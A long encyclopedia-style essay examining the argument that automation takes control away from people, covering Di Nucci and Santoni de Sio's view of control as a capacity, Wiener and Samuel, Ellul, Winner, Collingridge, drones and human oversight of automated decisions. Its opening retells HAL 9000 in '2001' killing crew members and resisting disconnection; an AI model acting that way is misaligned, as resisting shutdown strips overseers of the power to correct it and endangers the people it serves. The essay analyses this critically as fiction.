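# Does automation take control away from people? The loss-of-control argument and the reply that control is a capacity

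## The loss-of-control argument and its terms

The loss-of-control argument is that people should distrust a technology because using it reduces human control. Versions of it appear in disputes over military drones, self-driving cars and the software that banks use to assess borrowers, and much of the disagreement is about what "control" means. *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, by the philosophers Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2014), opens its discussion of the argument with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

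In the first part of the film, HAL is the perfect assistant. It works faster than the crew, makes no mistakes that anyone notices, and is pleasant to talk to. Then it reports a fault in an antenna that appears to work, and two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole outside the ship, cuts the life support of three crewmen in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down by pulling out its modules one by one. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio see the good HAL and the bad HAL as expressions of a single ambivalence in western culture, which welcomes the help of machines but fears handing tasks to them. Writers still use the film this way. The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* connects the killings with warnings that AI may progress beyond human control,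 and Szczerbakiewicz (2026), in *Daisy, Daisy, I'm Crazy*, asks whether HAL is a "hostile AI assistant".

HAL does the same work before and after the trouble starts in the film, and the crew is no more involved in it before than after. Only the crew's ability to stop HAL changes. If controlling a ship means running it oneself, the astronauts had lost control before anything went wrong. But if control means being able to correct or disconnect the computer, they lose it only when HAL resists, and not completely, since Bowman does reach the modules. The fear of HAL therefore covers two arguments, one that people lose control when a machine does the work and one that they lose it when they cannot correct the machine. Whether real machines resist correction is a factual question that a film cannot settle.

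### Two versions of the argument

The first version rests on direct control, the control that people exercise by consciously performing a task or attending to it. It has three premises:

1. When people automate a task, no person performs it or attends to it.
2. A person controls a task only so far as he or she performs it or attends to it.
3. Losing control of important tasks is a reason to reject the technology.

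Premises 1 and 2 together imply that nobody controls an automated task. With premise 3, they give a reason against automating any task that matters. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 describes how work gets done, and it is false wherever someone still watches the machine. Premise 2 is about what control is, and if it is true, it applies to a washing machine as much as to a missile. Premise 3 is a value judgement. A gain in safety might outweigh the reason it gives, and it assumes that somebody had control before the task was automated.

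The campaign against autonomous weapons relies on something close to premise 3. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a treaty to ban weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Part of the case is that such weapons take people out of the decision to kill, so compassion would no longer restrain the killing. Leaders who risked none of their own troops would find it easier to go to war, and after an unlawful attack it would be hard, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable. But Human Rights Watch's primary concern is protecting civilians, and it does not treat the absence of a human as bad in itself. Much of its case is that robots could not obey the laws of war, because they could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening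 enemy. A robot that could tell the difference would weaken that part of the case, but not the worry about liability. Premise 3 seems to need this sort of support, namely an account of what human control is good for in the task at hand.

The second, or capacity, version keeps premise 3 but replaces premise 2 with the claim that automation removes people's ability to understand, stop or reverse what happens. It no longer needs premise 1, since people can lose that ability even while someone is watching the machine. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made this version of the argument in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute. He said that people are too slow to respond to ultrafast events such as those in algorithmic trading, and that they cannot keep thousands of variables in mind or follow complicated mathematical models. This means that people cannot stop a process that moves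 too fast or tell when to stop one that is too complex to understand.

Override, the power to stop or change a particular output or operation of a system, also differs from reversal, the power to undo the decision to use the system at all. A family overrides a smoke alarm by silencing it over burnt toast, and reverses the decision to have one by taking it off the ceiling. A technology can leave people with one power but not the other, so the capacity version can be true to different degrees of different machines. Some arrangements also count as a loss of control on the capacity version but not on the direct-control version. One example is an operator who watches a screen all day, and so is attending to the task, but can't follow what the system is doing or halt it.

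Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio conclude that people have no reason to fear a machine merely because nobody is consciously steering it, since control is a capacity that people can have without exercising it. If they are right, premise 2 is false and the direct-control version fails. Their reply does not answer the capacity version, which already treats control as an ability and claims that people have lost it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio leave room for that claim when they add that anyone who wants to state the risks of automation must work out the limits of sustainable delegation.

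Conversely, suppose a bank proves that its staff can look up, explain and overturn any refusal its lending software issues. That answers the capacity version, at least for the bank's own control. But someone who accepts premise 2 will still object that nobody controlled what happened to the application, because nobody attended to it.

Only an objection to premise 3 answers both versions, and Yampolskiy's remarks contain one. He accepts machines making decisions as long as they decide as people would with enough intelligence, data and time. That will satisfy anyone who wants control for the sake of good outcomes, but not someone who minds being left out of the decision however well it turns out.

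### Delegation

Delegation means handing a task to another person, a machine or an automatic process in one's own body while keeping the goal that the task serves. For example, when a sensor turns on the lights in an office corridor, the people who work there still want to see where they are going, but they no longer flip the switch. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also count typing a PIN without thinking of the digits as delegation, in this case to the body. Delegation differs from surrender because the person keeps the goal. When HAL tries to kill the crew to continue the mission in its own way, it is no longer carrying out a task on their behalf.

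People can delegate more or less of a task. *Artificial Intelligence and New Paradigms of Human Decision Making* lists several dimensions along which a delegate's autonomy may grow, including how loosely the delegator specifies the task and how many control actions the delegator gives up. For example, someone asked to sort out dinner decides the menu, the budget and probably the time of the meal, whereas someone sent to buy a litre of milk decides very little.

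Premise 2 doesn't mention machines, so it applies equally to delegating to people. A manager who gives a report to a subordinate stops performing the task, and by the direct-control version loses as much control of it as one who gives it to a program. Spinellis makes a similar objection in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*. Managers delegate because their time, attention and expertise are limited, and nobody thinks worse of them for it, yet delegating to an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) is seen as irresponsible or even immoral. Spinellis sees signs of a moral panic in much of this resistance, and holds that what matters is the task, the controls and who remains accountable. The charge of inconsistency is a serious problem for the direct-control version. It is less serious for the capacity version, whose defenders can say that a manager knows how to question a subordinate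 and take the work back, but may not know how to do either with software. By including controls among the things that matter, Spinellis in effect accepts that somebody has to check the work.

People often bring in a machine to control a task better, which makes the fear of machines taking control look odd. Di Nucci later named this the "control paradox", according to The Living Library's description of his book. But people may also automate for other reasons. In a footnote to their chapter, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio concede that market pressure may explain why an outside system runs the office lights, whether or not it runs them better than the staff did.

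### Automated decisions and the people they concern

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. One example is a program that approves or refuses loan applications. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives examples from welfare benefits, recruitment and medical diagnosis. The software need not involve AI, so a program that applies a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone below a certain income, would qualify.

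The words "largely determines" matter because a person may sign off on a decision without influencing it. EU data protection law has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and adding a person is not always enough to avoid them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. EDPS classes software that only makes recommendations as partially automated, but where staff rely heavily on the recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

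The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system (the bank in the loan example), and the decision subject is the person about whom the system decides (the applicant). "Deployer" is the legal term in the EU's AI Act, which applies it to any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Yesiltuna (2026) traces how it replaced the word "user" as the Act took shape. The newer word is clearer, since an applicant who fills in a form on the bank's website is a user of the system in the ordinary sense but has no authority over it. Recital 13 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) states that using a system may affect people other than the deployer. These people may not know that a system is deciding about them, and the EDPS warns that this can create an imbalance of power.

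The distinction exposes a gap in the usual argument, which seldom specifies *whose* control shrinks. When a bank automates lending, the loan officer stops assessing applications, but the bank may keep the power to override every result. The applicant never assessed applications, so the direct-control version oddly implies that the person with the most at stake has lost no control.

### In, on and off the loop

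The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A human in the loop takes part in each decision. A driver using a navigation app is in the loop, because the app proposes a route but the driver steers. A human on the loop can override the system while it runs but does not take part in each decision. A driver using cruise control, for example, can brake at any time. A human off the loop can do neither once the system is in use. For example, an airbag inflates too quickly for anyone in the car to stop it.

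Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons in this way. A weapon either attacks only on a human command, attacks under an operator who can override it, or attacks without any human input, which the group calls "out of the loop". Other writers define the categories differently. A follow-up briefing by Human Rights Watch (2013) compares these terms with those of a US policy directive, in which "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. *Humans in the loop*, an editorial on automated decision-making by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, uses the phrase for any design that builds in human oversight, intervention and collaboration, which would include both cruise control and the navigation app. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little until the speaker explains what the human can do. A set of Council of Europe slides makes this point by placing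 the sentence "There will always be a human in the loop" next to "I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that", HAL's reply to an order from Bowman.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on which of the three positions a person is in. It is true when the person is off the loop, false when the person is in the loop, and false on the loop to the extent that the person is paying attention. The three positions are much less useful for judging the capacity version. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that it amounts to none. In support, it quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours autonomous weapons but still thinks that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

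### Scepticism about technology

In the loss-of-control argument, scepticism means distrust of a technology on the ground that it reduces human control. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use the word in this sense when they argue against "skepticism against technology" motivated by a supposed loss of control. In current debate, an "AI sceptic" is often someone who doubts that AI is dangerous or that it will ever achieve much, which is a different and sometimes opposite attitude. One person can hold both attitudes. They might think an AI like HAL is a fantasy and still object to loan decisions that no human has looked at.

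Distrust of this kind is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* treats Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as a turning point. The novel is set in a country that has banned all machines and punishes possession of one with death, because its people believe that continued technical improvement could produce a race of machines that would replace humankind. They fear what machines may become, so having a person supervise every machine would not lessen their fear. Philosophical writing on technology was mostly critical for most of the following century, though not all of it was about control. Martin Heidegger saw the grip of technology on modern society as a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that had been growing for almost 25 centuries.

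## Arguments that technology escapes human control

The best-known critics of technology describe people who are busy with their machines, and can sometimes switch them off, but still cannot direct what they have built. These critics seldom complain that people have stopped doing the work themselves. An early dispute about control took place in the journal *Science*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can act faster than its users can judge and correct it. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied four months later that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's. Taddeo and Floridi (2018) cite both men when they date the ethical debate about AI as a new form of agency to the 1960s.

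### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener argued that a machine can finish a job before anyone understands how it is doing it, even if people might eventually understand every machine they build. Criticism then comes too late to be useful, just as a driver who reacts too late hits the wall even if the brakes work.

For the same reason, an off switch is not enough. People may be able to stop a machine but not know until too late that they should. This version of the loss-of-control argument treats control as a capacity. Wiener compared the users of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they get no signals about the position of their limbs.

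Wiener describes a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The example illustrates Wiener's worry that a machine may pursue the purpose people gave it instead of the one they had in mind. It is a weaker illustration of his worry about speed, because bottles pile up slowly and anyone can look in the warehouse. His gravest case combines the two worries. Nobody can train a learning machine on real push-button wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country.

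Samuel's reply appeared on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as writing that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version that includes Wiener's name, which makes clear that Samuel meant to correct him.

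But Wiener had already answered Samuel on this point. He had opened his article in May by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. Even if Samuel's claim is entirely true, the warning about bottles and war games still stands, because the factory owner did put in the instruction to maximise output, and that instruction ruined him. Elsewhere in the article, Wiener revived Samuel Butler's fear of machines ruling people and compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. Samuel did answer that part, since a machine with no will of its own has no wish to dominate anyone.

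Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers program, which Samuel himself had written. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat him, and Wiener concluded too quickly that it had escaped Samuel's "completely effective control". Samuel could not predict the program's moves, but he could end the game, change the scoring or turn the computer off. He had lost control only if controlling a program means deciding each of its moves, so Wiener relied on something close to premise 2, the direct-control premise. A different account of control would remove this step from his argument but leave the rest intact.

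However, Samuel's explanation of why he lost supports Wiener's argument. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation that the program won because it could carry out in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, not because it used information or techniques that people could not have known. A person could not finish such an analysis in time to check a move during the game.

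Burck also recorded a better reply from Samuel, who held that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have, so people's ability to control machines will grow as they learn to build better ones. If that were right, nobody could build a machine that escaped human control. But Samuel assumed that programmers would specify how the machine proceeded, including how it learned. Developers now train neural networks on large amounts of data and can get a capable system without understanding how it works. Wiener had expected something like this, and wrote that the new programming techniques would leave designers without an effective understanding of how a machine reached its conclusions.

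Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was no threat to man and that some perplexing problems should "in all justice" go to machines. Samuel (1981) still held this view, and in a comment on an older paper of Wiener's he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought the good that computers had done showed Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. Two decades without a catastrophe count against predictions of disaster, but they don't show that people could have stepped in if something had gone wrong, and Samuel himself estimated that computers were a million times faster than the brain.

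David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler also raised the point about speed. Burck described their warning that military computers would react too fast for the people who nominally made the judgements. Johnson and Kobler also complained that a computer's neat, decisive answers tempt people to skip judgements they can still make. Officials might let it plot a highway's route from physical data and never ask whether the road would be ugly. This comes closer to the direct-control version, since the officials can reject the route but don't think about it. But the complaint is still about a bad road, and Johnson and Kobler would have much less to object to if the road turned out well without the officials' attention.

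Burck replied that businesses would not let this happen, because a company that surrendered its judgement to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors.

### Ellul and technological determinism

Competition can also push people into methods they would rather avoid. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul built a much broader theory around pressures of this kind in *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964). He used "technique" to mean all the rationally developed methods that are the most efficient in their field at a given time. Assembly lines, filing systems and advertising campaigns are examples.

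Ellul claimed that technique develops by its own logic. Once people can measure which method is most efficient, he argued, the choice is already made, and the person who supposedly chooses only records the result. Each technique also creates problems that require another. After the flying shuttle sped up weaving in the eighteenth century, weavers ran short of yarn. Spinning machines then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom followed. Inventors made each of these machines deliberately, but on Ellul's account they were solving a problem created by the previous machine, and efficiency determined which solution was adopted.

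This argument does not depend on the direct-control premise. Ellul's engineers attend closely to their work but still don't control how technique develops, because in practice they cannot choose a less efficient method. Since they lack the ability to choose otherwise, the reply from Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio does not apply to his argument.

The weak point in Ellul's argument is the idea of a single most efficient method. A method is efficient only relative to a goal, and a city that wants quiet streets will rank ways of moving people differently from one that wants fast journeys. People also turn down techniques that work. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 its voters narrowly refused to let it open. Ellul left some room for such cases in his foreword to the American edition, where he allowed that his forecast would fail if enough people became aware of the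 threat and asserted their freedom against it. His "logic" is therefore a strong tendency, which is more believable but less alarming.

Many readers call Ellul a technological determinist. Technological determinism combines two claims: that technology develops along its own path whatever people want, and that this development determines the shape of society. Someone can accept part of this, as the computer scientist Robert Fano did in remarks that appeared with *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a press interview with Wiener. Fano compared computing to a river and said that anyone who tried to stop it would be swamped, but that people could build dams and control the flow.

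Bruce Bimber argued in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990) that much of what is called technological determinism is not really determinism. If people adopt efficient methods because their culture prizes efficiency, their culture explains the outcome. If technologies have unforeseen effects, the future is uncertain, which is nearly the opposite of being fixed in advance.

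### Winner on runaway technology

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) examined the idea that technology has run out of control as a theme in political thought. He did not simply endorse the idea, but asked why so many thinkers had found it convincing and what they had noticed. He thought the word "technology" was part of the trouble. In a 1909 dictionary it meant the science of the industrial arts. By 1961 it meant all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods, and in ordinary speech it had come to cover organisations and methods too. A 1964 speech at Berkeley first suggested the subject to Winner. The speaker urged students to throw their bodies on the gears of a "machine", meaning their university, which suggests that a complaint about technology may be a complaint about an institution.

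Winner distinguished several possible meanings of the complaint. One is *technological drift*, in which people introduce each innovation for a purpose but nobody intends the combined result. For example, households in the American South bought air conditioners to stay cool in August, and each household controlled its own thermostat. Together, the air conditioners helped draw millions of people to hot states and pushed peak electricity demand into the summer, and nobody controlled these combined effects.

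Drift doesn't depend on the direct-control premise, since more attention to thermostats would not have helped anyone steer the settlement of the South. But nobody could steer it before air conditioning either, so societies seem to lack a capacity they need rather than to have lost one to machines. This weakens drift as a reason to distrust new technology in particular.

*Reverse adaptation* means that people adjust their ends to fit the means available. A school might buy a machine that marks multiple-choice tests because it wants to find out what its pupils know, and end up teaching whatever the machine can mark. Neither version of the loss-of-control argument describes this problem, because the head teacher may study every result and could get rid of the machine at any time, but no longer sees a reason to. It is also hardly delegation any more, since the school has not kept its original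 goal. Anyone who defends control as a capacity needs to explain why the power to stop something is worth having when people's wishes have already adapted to it.

The *loss of agency* through complexity is a plainer case of lost capacity. Winner argued that large systems have so many interdependent parts that the people inside them understand only their own part, and the people who rely on them understand even less, so neither group can change the whole or say who is responsible for it. In November 1965, for example, a protective relay tripped at a power station in Ontario, and within minutes the power failure had spread to about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Operators were at their posts, but they could not see what was happening across the network in time to contain the failure, and investigators needed several days to trace it to the relay.

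Winner does not conclude that machines have wills or that people are helpless. In his last chapter, he reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a story about neglect, in which Victor Frankenstein makes a creature and then runs away from it. He compares technologies to legislation because both set lasting terms for how people live, and he thinks people should debate them with similar care. He also proposes "epistemological Luddism", which means deliberately disconnecting or dismantling a system temporarily to learn what depends on it. This proposal would make little sense if he thought people had permanently lost the power to reverse their technological choices.

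### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the economy and daily life depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's example is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could do something about dust, but they could not have known about traffic jams, smog or towns that people can barely cross on foot. By the time these problems appeared, people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive.

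This argument describes the loss of a capacity more exactly than the others here, because it specifies which power is lost and when. Drivers still have the power of override, since any of them can brake, but society loses the power of reversal. The argument would hold even if every driver paid perfect attention, so it does not depend on the direct-control premise.

The history of leaded petrol suggests that Collingridge was right that late change is difficult but overstated the dilemma. Oil companies began to sell leaded petrol in the 1920s, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning almost at once. Public health scientists warned at the time that exhaust fumes would poison the public. The danger was therefore visible while the technology was still new, but the critics lacked the power to stop it. People kept the power to reverse the decision, although they took about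 a century to use it fully. Countries phased out leaded petrol from the 1970s onwards, which required refineries and car makers to adapt, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

Because forecasts are unreliable, Collingridge wanted decision-makers to favour options that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than distrust technology in general. For example, a country might build many small power stations of different types instead of a few huge ones of the same design. This advice fits well with the view that control is a capacity, because following it protects people's ability to change course without requiring them to steer at every moment.

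### The objection that people choose their technologies

The philosopher Joseph Pitt rejects the idea that technology is autonomous. In *Thinking About Technology* (2000), he describes technology as "humanity at work". On this view, technology consists of the many tools and practices that people make and use, and is not a single thing that could escape their control. When a tool does harm, someone designed it badly, used it badly or failed to plan, and blaming technology excuses that person.

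Pitt's objection works against anyone who treats technique as an agent, as Ellul sometimes seems to. It is much weaker against Wiener and Collingridge, for the same reason Samuel's reply was. Samuel and Pitt both trace what a machine does back to human decisions, but the fact that people made a decision doesn't show that they can now correct it. For example, people chose cars one street and one purchase at a time, and a city that regrets the choice still has the roads it built for them.

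The social construction of technology, a school of research in sociology and history, provides the evidence for human choice that Pitt's argument needs. Its founding paper, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), follows the development of the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker found that different groups saw different machines in the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which in hindsight looks like a clumsy step towards the modern one. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and dangerous, whereas many women and older men thought it unsafe. The air-filled tyre had no fixed meaning either. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and sporting cyclists, who didn't mind being shaken, laughed at it until riders using it began to win races.

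This is a problem for Ellul because his argument needs a measure of efficiency that settles which design wins, and people were still arguing about what a bicycle was for. Once they stopped arguing, the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres looked like the obvious best design, but that was partly because its supporters had won. One case can't show that efficiency never decides the outcome, and the air tyre's speed did persuade the racers.

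Winner replied to this school in a 1993 article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He accepted that people shape technologies, but objected that the sociologists had explained where designs come from while showing little interest in what the designs do to people. He also questioned their method of following the "relevant social groups". Researchers identify these groups by who took part in the argument over a design, so they may miss people who had no voice in it or whom the powerful kept out. He thought the sociologists also had little to offer anyone who wanted to choose better, because they declined to judge whether a choice was good or bad.

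An example from his earlier essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) shows why the missing groups matter. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass along the row. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By one estimate, about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. People chose this technology, and the researchers and large growers had control over its design. The pickers had controlled the harvest directly by doing it by hand, but that gave them no say over the machine.

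## Control as a capacity rather than an activity

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are interested in cases where people stop doing a task themselves but keep their power over it, the reverse of the tomato pickers' case. They deny premise 2 of the direct-control argument, which ties control of a task to performing it or attending to it. They argue that control is a capacity, whereas controlling is an activity, such as watching, steering or doing the task. People can have a capacity without using it, just as a Portuguese speaker can speak Portuguese even while she is silent.

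### Skill, the bank guard and walking

The argument starts from how people become skilled. An experienced tennis player, unlike a beginner, doesn't have to look at her racket to get it to the ball. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio describe her as delegating part of the stroke to her body. She can do this because she has mastered it, and they think it would be a mistake not to, since delegating frees her mind for other things. As her control over the game grows, she does less controlling. They call this only superficially paradoxical. It would be a real paradox if control consisted in controlling, so they try to show that people can have either one without the other.

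Their example of controlling without having control is a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night and finds out in the morning that robbers got in from underneath. In their second example, someone who cannot play tennis may concentrate as hard as he likes on the ball and his arm, but he still won't control the shot.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use ordinary walking as an example of control without controlling. Adults walk along a pavement without minding their steps, and nobody concludes that their steps are out of control. Having mastered walking gives them all the control they need. The paper quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who contrasted this with the walking of a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. The mountaineer thinks about every movement, but walking seldom requires such care.

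The argument then runs as follows:

1. A person can be controlling something without having control over it, as the guard was.
2. A person can have control over something without controlling it, as a walker does.
3. Control is therefore not the activity of controlling but a capacity.
4. People who delegate a task hand over only the activity.
5. Delegation therefore need not reduce control, as long as people keep overall control over whatever now performs the task.

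Step 3 goes a little further than the examples, which show that control and controlling are different but not that control is a capacity. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio write that control is definitely not an activity and "possibly not even a state", and they say they are not offering a full account of it. A capacity is still the natural candidate because it explains the examples. The walker could correct a stumble, whereas the man who can't play tennis could not place the ball whatever he did.

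Step 4 also needs care, because people can lose an ability by not using it. A Portuguese speaker who moves abroad and never speaks the language may be unable to speak it after thirty years. People who delegate a task give up only the activity at first, but they may later lose the capacity too.

### The office lights

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's main example of delegation to a machine is automatic corridor lighting in a university department. They argue that the staff have outsourced monitoring the lights without losing control over them. The staff may even have gained some control, since the system turns off lights that a lazy or forgetful person would have left on, and so gives the department more control over its energy use.

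Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the staff have control over the lights, even though none of them operates them, because the staff can undo the arrangement. They chose automatic lighting in a department meeting and could reverse the decision in another. If university administrators had installed the lights and the staff had no influence on the decision, the staff would have no control, however well the lights suited them. The two philosophers also consider whether control requires a switch-off button, and they give one answer for office lights and another for armed drones.

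The staff's capacity to control the lights is quite different from a walker's capacity to control her steps. A walker relies on her skill at walking and can correct a bad step at once, whereas the staff rely on a vote. Someone who finds the corridor too dark has to wait for the next meeting and then persuade her colleagues. The vote gives the staff the power of reversal but not of override, so the analogy between bodies and machines is looser than the word "capacity" suggests.

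The vote also belongs to the department as a whole. Someone who often reads in the corridor may sit so still that the sensor fails to detect her and the lights go off. She has one vote out of twenty, so although the department controls the lights, it is much less clear that she does. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio come close to admitting this in a footnote. They argue that if a guest recommended a more efficient system, the staff could not reasonably reply that the matter was out of their hands. The footnote adds that this intuition depends partly on the staff using the lights and being happy with them. This fits awkwardly with their view that being happy with the lights gives no control to people without a vote. If having a vote is what matters, the unhappy reader should have as much control as her contented colleagues.

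Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish the weaker claim that outsourcing the activity of controlling need not reduce control from the stronger claim that it may increase control. They don't choose between them, because either would defeat the view that automation as such takes control away.

The weaker claim is enough to refute premise 2, since the premise is false if there is even one case of delegation without loss of control. But one case isn't enough to establish which other machines are like the office lights. The conclusion that there is nothing to be afraid of holds only "as long as we maintain control over the whole system". Defenders of the capacity version doubt that this condition is met, so they could accept all five steps and be just as afraid.

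### Drones, a bicycle lock and choosing not to choose

Di Nucci (2016) applied the argument to military drones in a short essay, *Are drones out of control?*. The worry he addresses is that, because drones keep soldiers out of danger and may kill fewer bystanders, armed forces will hand them more and more tasks until people have lost control over decisions about life and death. Di Nucci notes that one could doubt whether short-term benefits would lead people that far, but he prefers to deny that delegation is a loss of control. He argues that delegating control, whether to a person or to a system, normally increases it. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2014 chapter, which was only that delegation *may* increase control.

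Di Nucci's first argument for this rule borrows the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "choosing not to choose". People often let a friend or an expert decide for them because they lack information or fear making a mistake, and some pay for this. Di Nucci points out that choosing not to choose is itself a choice and infers that delegating control is likewise a form of control. He adds that people usually benefit from delegating because they delegate to someone better placed than themselves.

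The parallel is sound for the moment when a person delegates, but it doesn't show that she has control afterwards. Someone who puts her savings into an irrevocable trust may be choosing wisely, but she can't take the money back later. Di Nucci could reply that she has surrendered her savings rather than delegated their management. But then a person who delegates keeps control because she can reverse her choice, not because she made it.

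People may also hand over more choices than they realise. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (Catena, Tummolini and Santucci, 2025) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that autonomy is self-control. It argues that recommender systems, which suggest what to watch, read or buy, can increase self-control by filtering information, but can also work as a "remote control" that narrows a person's options. For example, a viewer may let a film service show her forty films so that she doesn't have to scroll through ten thousand. But she doesn't choose which films it leaves out, and she may never learn what they were.

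Di Nucci's other example is his bicycle, which stood locked in the courtyard while he wrote the essay. He hadn't brought it into his office or spent the day watching it, but he argues that he had more control over it this way, because the lock guarded it better than he could. This example is more convincing than the corridor because the bicycle's owner doesn't depend on a vote and has the key, so he can undo the arrangement whenever he likes.

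If he then drops the key down a drain, the bicycle is as safe from thieves as before, but he can no longer ride it home. The lock gave him security, but he had control only while he could also open it. Di Nucci could reply that riding home was one of the cyclist's goals too, so losing the key made him worse off by his own standard. That seems right, but it means nobody can tell whether delegation has increased control without deciding which goals to count.

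Di Nucci objects that armed drones make targeted killing acceptable at home and abroad, because a government can attack without sending soldiers who might look like an occupying army. He does not defend how the United States has used drones. He cites the Obama administration's estimate that strikes by drones and manned aircraft killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians from 2009 to 2015, though other estimates go up to 800 civilians. He thinks many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones.

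Di Nucci holds that this problem has nothing to do with philosophical questions about control. That is hard to accept, because on his own account control is a capacity, and armed drones gave a president the capacity to kill particular people far away with few political consequences. The problem he describes is an increase in one party's control over the lives of others. Nyholm (2023) argues in *A new control problem?* that the usual debate about AI treats maximum control as good and losing control as bad, although some kinds of control, such as control over other people, are ethically problematic. If drones do increase control, that will not reassure the people they fly over, though it may reassure those who command them.

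### The control paradox

Di Nucci later developed these ideas in a book, *The Control Paradox* (2020). The paradox in the title is that people often introduce new technologies to improve their control over a task, but software, AI and robots often cause understandable fears that machines are taking control away.

A technology can be meant to increase people's control and also be feared for reducing it without contradiction, since it can fail to achieve its purpose and the fear can be mistaken. A contradiction would arise only if the same technology gave the same people both more and less control over the same thing, in the same sense of "control". On the capacity account, the senses differ, because people lose direct control of a task but keep, or even gain, overall control of the practice it belongs to.

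But the people who gain control are sometimes not the ones who fear losing it. The publisher's description of Di Nucci's book mentions revelations in 2018 that social media had undue influence on the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose a political campaign uses social media to reach the voters it is most likely to sway. The campaign gains control, and the voters worry about losing theirs. They never delegated their votes to the campaign, so distinguishing direct from overall control doesn't relieve their worry.

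The book's chapter titles suggest that Di Nucci had become more cautious. In 2014 he and Santoni de Sio called the delegation of control "a form of empowerment". One chapter of the book is titled "Control and the Empowerment Illusion", and another, on smartphones "from Empowerment to Surveillance", contrasts local with global control. The book's topics also include autonomous weapons, medical AI, football's video assistant referees and the control that voters delegate to politicians. Published reviews of it are hard to find.

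*Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses the phrase "control paradox" for a different idea, that the more people try to control AI by technical means, the more complex the system may become and the weaker their control. For example, a bank that buys a second program to check its lending software must understand both programs and the connections between them. This is a claim about capacity, so distinguishing control from controlling does not answer it. Di Nucci's paradox concerns people who fear losing control when they may be gaining it, whereas the bank may be losing control through the measures it took to keep it.

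### Whether the examples show what they should

One can object that the guard did have control over the entrance, which she was watching and which nobody came through. She lacked control over the vault, but she was not watching it. On this description, the example doesn't show that anyone can be controlling something without having control over it.

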